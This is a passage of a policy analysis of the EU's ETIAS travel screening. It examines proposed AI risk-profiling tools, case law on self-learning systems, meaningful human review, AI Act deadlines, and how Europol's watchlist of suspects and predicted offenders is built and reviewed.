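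Jones and Lanneau also argue that consultancy studies of this kind mostly make proposals look independent when officials have more or less settled them. The workshops with Frontex and eu-LISA fit that description. But they also report a counterexample, in which the consultancy Deloitte designed a "centre of excellence" for AI at eu-LISA and the agency seems to have dropped it. When Statewatch asked about this, eu-LISA replied that it was preparing an AI strategy to organise its internal governance and comply with the EU's AI Act.

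In April 2026, Statewatch wrote that eu-LISA had announced ETIAS could use AI, though it was still unclear how. It quoted the legal scholar Niovi Vavoula, who warned that "all options are open". Permission to use AI does not amount to a decision to build the tools in the study.

In the same article, Statewatch goes further and writes that, according to the eu-LISA report, AI tools could entirely process a decision marking someone as a risk. The report does not support this if "decision" means a refusal, because the consultants present the screening tools as aids to human decisions. The law also requires officials to review every hit, as Statewatch notes earlier in the article.

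The claim may come from RP.07, the proposal for verifying hits. A neural network trained on past data would label cases "hit-candidates" or "no-hit-candidates", and the consultants call the more likely label the "final decision/ inference". Officials would then see the result on a dashboard. So a weaker version of Statewatch's point holds. AI could suggest the risky group, check the profile and sort the hits, and a traveller's case could reach the National Unit without any official having worked out why that group is risky.

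Another flaw in RP.07 is that it would use a model to predict hits from patterns, although ordinary software can establish with certainty whether an application matches a fixed indicator. People would also no longer be able to read the rule being applied.

### The passenger-data judgment

The closest ruling by the EU Court of Justice is its judgment of 21 June 2022 in case C-817/19. The Ligue des droits humains, which also brought the Belgian challenge to ETIAS, had contested Belgium's law on passenger name records (PNR). Under an EU directive, airlines send booking data to national police units, which check it against databases and "pre-determined criteria" for spotting terrorists and serious criminals.

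In paragraph 194, the Court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, in particular the criteria and their weighting, without human intervention or review. In paragraph 195, it added that because such technology is opaque, it may be impossible to understand why a program flagged someone. That could make the human review pointless and deprive the person of an effective remedy, especially if they want to argue that the result was discriminatory.

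The Court's wording is narrower than Statewatch's summary, which described it as a bar on using AI to identify risk criteria. Paragraph 194 probably permits officials to study a group suggested by clustering software and then write a fixed indicator, because the software cannot alter that indicator and anyone with access can read it. RP.07 is more likely to conflict with the ruling, because the consultants wanted models to retrain on request, when new data arrive or automatically when performance drops, with people validating the result. Whether that validation counts as human review would depend on how much the validators could understand, and a neural network is hard to explain even if nobody retrains it.

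The Court also noted that human review in 2018 and 2019 found that at least five in six people flagged by the automated PNR checks had been flagged wrongly. It therefore required people to review each match individually, under clear criteria, and their conclusion to take priority over the automated result. Authorities must help those affected understand how the program and its criteria work, but don't necessarily have to disclose them during the administrative procedure. If the case goes to court, the judge must be able to examine both, and so must the person concerned, except where state security is at stake.

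How much of this applies to ETIAS is debatable. Paragraph 194 concerns the meaning of a word in the PNR directive, whereas the ETIAS Regulation refers to indicators "established by the ETIAS Central Unit". PNR checks are also only for fighting terrorism and serious crime, while ETIAS covers immigration and disease too.

But the Court's concerns about opacity and remedies rest on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds EU agencies and the states applying the ETIAS Regulation. An ETIAS refusal also affects travellers more directly than a PNR match, because it stops the journey. The requirements on review and remedies should therefore apply to ETIAS at least as strictly. The case for extending the ban on self-learning systems to ETIAS is good but less certain, and the pending Belgian case will not necessarily settle it because it concerns a different question.

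### When human review becomes a formality

The ban on automatic refusals protects travellers only if reviewers are willing to disagree with the software. Gugliotta and Elbi (2024) argue in *Will AI "Subtly" Take Over Decision-making in the EU Migration Context* that reviewers may gradually stop disagreeing with it. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and a parallel rule binds EU agencies. Read literally, these rules do not apply once an official signs off on the result. Gugliotta and Elbi want them to also cover decisions in which the human contribution is meaningless.

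In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice similarly held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, a profile hit could count as a decision if National Units nearly always followed it. The analogy is imperfect, because a hit leads to an examination and the National Unit must assess the individual case. Even if a hit did count as a decision, the screening would not necessarily be unlawful, because Article 22 allows EU law to authorise automated decisions if it provides suitable safeguards.

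Reviewers reject five out of six PNR matches, which is evidence against the pessimistic view that they rubber-stamp them. ETIAS officials may find it harder to reject a match, because a police unit can look for links to a crime, while they have only a prediction to assess. They also have more incentive to refuse travellers than to approve them. If an official approves someone who then commits a crime, the mistake may become public, but a wrongly refused tourist stays away, so that mistake is less likely to be noticed.

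Statistics such as the share of profile hits that end in refusal, and whether that share rises over time, could show whether review is working. For visas, the requirements in eu-LISA's study include data on hits against risk indicators and on refusals linked to them. The corresponding list for ETIAS includes grounds for refusal but no count of indicator hits. Unless another source provides that count, outsiders will struggle to tell whether reviewers assess hits carefully or routinely approve the software's suggestions.

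Refused travellers have the same difficulty in their own cases. Karaiskou and Vavoula, in *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, treat profiling in ETIAS and VIS as a problem of access to remedies, in and out of court. This approach has an advantage over disputing whether decisions are "solely" automated, because a person needs to know why the software singled them out even if a conscientious official made the final decision.

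### The AI Act and the delayed launch

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, treats software that assesses the security, migration or health risk of people entering the EU as high-risk. Providers of such systems must manage risks, test for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. However, AI components of large EU databases have until 31 December 2030 to comply if they enter service before 2 August 2027.

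The Act's outright prohibitions, data protection law and the Charter all still apply, so Jones and Lanneau overstate when they call this a "total exemption" until 2030. But they are right that, in practice, an AI tool could screen travellers for more than three years without meeting the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems.

ETIAS could lose this extra time through its delays, because the deadline depends on when the AI component enters service, not on when the EU passed the ETIAS law. Its AI tools could qualify if ETIAS opens in the first half of 2027, but any that start with it will miss the cut-off if it opens after 2 August. A clustering tool in the CRRS might still meet the deadline, because EES data are already accumulating and the tool would not have to wait for ETIAS. That gives eu-LISA some incentive to put AI tools into service early, although nothing public shows that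 it plans to do so.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. According to The National Law Review's report on its entry into force, the law postponed the general compliance deadlines for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses such as border control. The Commission's original proposal did not change the separate deadlines for EU databases. A new ETIAS tool that entered service in 2028 would therefore have to comply from the start, while one that entered service in early 2027 could wait until the end of 2030.

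Some of the matching software may not be subject to these duties. The AI Act's recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules written by people, and this could include software that compares an application with fixed indicators. Gugliotta and Elbi think that the ETIAS and VIS tools can qualify as AI, and they point to Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision about them. But the Act covers affected people who are in the EU, and most ETIAS applicants will apply from outside it. Jones and Lanneau object that the Act leaves out people elsewhere, even when EU systems specifically target them.

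## The watchlist of suspects and possible future offenders

The ETIAS watchlist targets particular people, whereas the screening rules pick out groups of travellers. Europol and the member states add the details of people they connect with terrorism or other serious crime, and the software checks every application against those details. The EU plans to check visa applicants against the same list.

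### Who goes on the list

Article 34 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) allows authorities to list anyone they suspect of having committed or taken part in a terrorist offence or other serious crime. They may also list people they expect to commit one if they have "factual indications or reasonable grounds", based on an overall assessment of the person.

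These predictions trouble the critics in Statewatch's *Development of EU border police watchlist is “progressing well”*, published in May 2023. Citing a study for the European Parliament that called the list "future-oriented", Statewatch pointed out that officials would judge travellers on what they may do as well as on what they may have done.

Statewatch described these people as those who "may" commit offences. The legal test is stricter: officials must believe that the person *will* commit one. But nobody can check that prediction at the time, and Article 34 does not state what an overall assessment must include, so a careless official could list someone for little more than knowing suspected criminals.

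The same category appears in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026), which accompany a proposed new Europol law. Europol could hold data on expected offenders under that law even if the watchlist did not exist. ETIAS adds a direct consequence for the person, who may be unable to travel.

### What an entry contains

A watchlist entry needs only one piece of data, which does not have to be a name. This can be a surname, alias, date of birth, passport details, home address, email address, phone number, IP address or the contact details of a firm or organisation. Authorities add the first name, place of birth, sex and nationality if they have them.

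Police may find a phone number in a terrorist's contacts without knowing whose it is, and a traveller who gives that number on the ETIAS form is worth a closer look. But people share many of the details on the watchlist, so an entry for a suspect's home address could match the whole family, and one for an IP address could match everybody who applied from the same hotel.

The number of innocent people who match a watchlist entry depends heavily on how much detail the entry contains. Suppose a million people apply and one in 500 has the suspect's surname. An entry with only the surname would match 2,000 applications. If the applicants' birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,900 days, adding the suspect's date of birth would reduce the expected number of chance matches to 2,000 / 21,900, or about 0.09. This assumes the software requires both items to match, and a looser rule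 would produce more false hits.

### The checks before entry

Under Article 35 of the same EU law, Europol or the member state must first decide whether the information is "adequate, accurate and important enough" for the list. It must also estimate how the entry would affect the share of applications that officials process by hand, and check whether the data match an alert in the Schengen Information System (SIS).

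eu-LISA has to supply software for the workload estimate. The estimate should help people with common names, but only as a side effect, and Article 35 doesn't require anyone to abandon an entry that would produce thousands of matches. The Commission's draft technical rules graded the impact of an entry as "low" or "high" and left the thresholds to the National Units, which would set them for each authority in their country. The EDPS (2021) asked how many thresholds there would be and how the Commission would ensure that they were consistent. By September 2023, a Frontex working group preparing the Screening Board was discussing the threshold, according to a Europol report quoted by Statewatch, so a common approach may yet emerge.

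The SIS check matters more for the fairness of the list. The authority must not add data to the watchlist if SIS already contains a matching alert, and if the conditions for a new SIS alert are met, it must give priority to entering one. The watchlist therefore mainly contains cases that do not qualify for SIS, which raises the worry that they don't qualify because the evidence is too weak.

That worry is justified, but thin evidence is not the only possible reason to use the watchlist instead of SIS. With the unidentified phone number, the evidence may be good, but it would be hard to write an alert for a person nobody can name. The law does not limit the watchlist to such cases, though, so an authority can also use it for a fully identified person whom it distrusts but cannot justify putting in SIS.

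In 2025 the EDPS advised Europol on procedures for information alerts, a type of SIS entry based on data from non-EU countries, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). If Europol's better-documented foreign suspects are entered in SIS this way, those left for its part of the watchlist will tend to be people it knows less about.

### When an applicant matches

A watchlist match goes through the same review as most other hits and never leads to an automatic refusal.

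If a single member state made the watchlist entry, its own National Unit normally decides. Its officials can most easily access the evidence and see whether it is weak, but they are judging a suspicion raised by their own country.

Applicants are worse off if data from several countries produces hits, because any of those countries can force a refusal. One country's prediction can keep a person out of nearly the whole Schengen area, even if the officials handling the case find it unconvincing.

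### Finding out and getting off

Articles 34 and 35 do not require authorities to tell people that they are on the list. Those who never apply, or whose applications succeed, will probably never find out. Refused applicants can ask for their file on appeal, but authorities will most want to withhold the police intelligence in it.

The Guidance Board's non-binding note on remedies is directly relevant to this problem because, according to Riehle, it also covers decisions that rely on sensitive data. The EDPS announced the note in November 2025, but its annual report dates what appears to be the same note to March.

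Removal from the watchlist depends mostly on the authorities that made the entries. Europol and the member states must review the accuracy of their entries at least once a year. They must withdraw entries that are out of date, or for which the original reasons are "proven" to no longer apply. An acquittal might be proof enough for a suspect, but it is much harder to say what would prove that somebody is not going to commit a crime. Article 35 sets no expiry date, so an entry based on a prediction could stay on the watchlist through repeated reviews because nothing had happened to refute the prediction. A fairer rule would require officials to justify such entries afresh each year or delete them.

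### Europol's preparations

Most of what outsiders know about Europol's work on the watchlist comes from two of its progress reports. In the first, from April 2023, Europol wrote that the watchlist was "progressing well". The agency was developing internal tools to select, check and assess possible entries, as well as functions to update and delete them.

The second report covers April to September 2023, and Statewatch published its account in January 2024. By then Europol had chosen selection criteria, and it planned to create entries only after assessing each one individually for quality, completeness and "operational value". This safeguard would rule out copying whole databases into the watchlist. However, operational value measures usefulness to the police, so an entry can rate highly even when the suspicion behind it is weak.

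Europol had also contacted "key Third Parties" outside the EU about the future use of their data in ETIAS. It argued that identifying dangerous travellers often depends on information from their countries of origin. In its summary, Statewatch describes Europol as "seeking permission" to use these data, but the passage it quotes describes only outreach to raise awareness and does not mention consent.

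The passage concerns ETIAS in general, including the separate comparison with Europol's own files. But Article 34 does not exclude foreign information from the watchlist, so the same data could support an entry there. A government could describe an opponent as a criminal, a danger familiar from Interpol's passport database. Europol wrote that it exchanges personal data under agreements with "trusted" partners. This reduces the risk but does not remove it, since a reliable partner can still be wrong about one person, and a National Unit may be unable to check.

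Staffing was a more immediate problem. Frontex had agreed to transfer 25 posts to Europol until 2027, but Europol said it needed 38 full-time posts. Europol also relied on outside contractors, whom it could keep for no more than two years under Dutch law. It warned that without more money it might miss its 60-hour deadline for giving opinions on applications.

Even when Europol's opinion arrives on time, waiting for it takes up much of the National Unit's 96 hours. If it is late or never arrives, officials have a match with a police database but no explanation for it. They might refuse a harmless traveller to be safe, or approve a dangerous one because they cannot see why Europol was interested.

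### One list or several

The Commission must set the watchlist's technical specifications. Its draft provided that each national authority "shall only have access to their own watchlist". In comments of January 2021, the EDPS accepted that this broadly fitted the principle of using no more data than necessary, but noted that the wording might imply several watchlists, including national ones, which Articles 34 and 35 do not provide for. It asked the Commission to specify which data each authority and Europol could see.

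Statewatch reported this as a warning that the decision might allow national watchlists in breach of the law. That reading is fair, though slightly stronger than the original. The draft may have meant only that each authority would see its own entries in a common list. If countries did keep separate lists, a person could get their name removed from one and remain on another.

The EDPS also found smaller gaps in the draft. It treated any change to an entry as a new entry, which usefully triggers the checks again, but it did not specify what would happen to the old version. If the old version stayed, a mistake could keep producing hits after it had been corrected. The draft also provided for "business monitoring" records but did not mention the logs that the Regulation requires for checking whether officials used the data lawfully.

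It is hard to tell whether the Commission fixed any of this. When Statewatch wrote in May 2023, the Commission had adopted its decision but had not made it public. eu-LISA's management board had separately approved technical specifications for the watchlist in June 2021, after no voting member objected. However, eu-LISA's *The notification to complete a written procedure* (2021) contains no technical detail.

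### The EDPS's 2025 opinion and Europol's secrecy

Europol's management board was to set out the agency's own procedures in a decision, and Europol sent a draft to the EDPS. On 4 March, the EDPS (2025) issued Opinion 2/2025 on the draft. According to the EDPS's annual report, the main recommendations were that Europol should have clear, detailed and well-documented criteria for judging whether data are adequate, accurate and relevant enough to enter, and should regularly review whether the conditions for listing someone still hold. The EDPS considers these safeguards essential because being on a Europe-wide watchlist interferes significantly with a person's rights.

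These recommendations address the two weakest points in Article 35. Written criteria would let a supervisor test what counts as "important enough", and a review of the conditions would go further than checking that a phone number is still current. Europol had reported choosing its criteria about eighteen months earlier, so the advice suggests that the EDPS was not satisfied that the draft made them precise enough. The opinion applies only to Europol, but national authorities, which the EDPS does not supervise, will also enter names.

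It is unclear whether Europol has adopted the decision. Europol's *Public Summary of the 143rd Management Board Meeting* (2025) does not mention the watchlist, though at that June 2025 meeting the board also took note of written procedures that the summary does not describe. The Guidance Board discussed the watchlist in Warsaw on 1 and 2 October 2025. FRA, which took part, announced the topic but no conclusions.

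Europol has also become less willing to release its progress reports. In December 2024, an applicant asked the Council for the twelfth report, dated 8 November 2024. According to the reply, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Public access to documents* (2025), Europol refused to release any of it because disclosing details of ongoing work, costs and risks would jeopardise its ability to do its job. The Council found that it could not release even parts of the report because the contents formed "an inseparable whole". The applicant appealed in February 2025, arguing that the public needs to know the costs and risks of a system that will process the data of millions of people.

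Europol has a good reason to withhold some information, since a suspect who knew the selection criteria could try to avoid meeting them. A blanket refusal is harder to defend, because the 2023 reports dealt largely with staffing, software delays and workshops, which Europol could presumably separate from anything sensitive. Frontex has also published an equivalent report.
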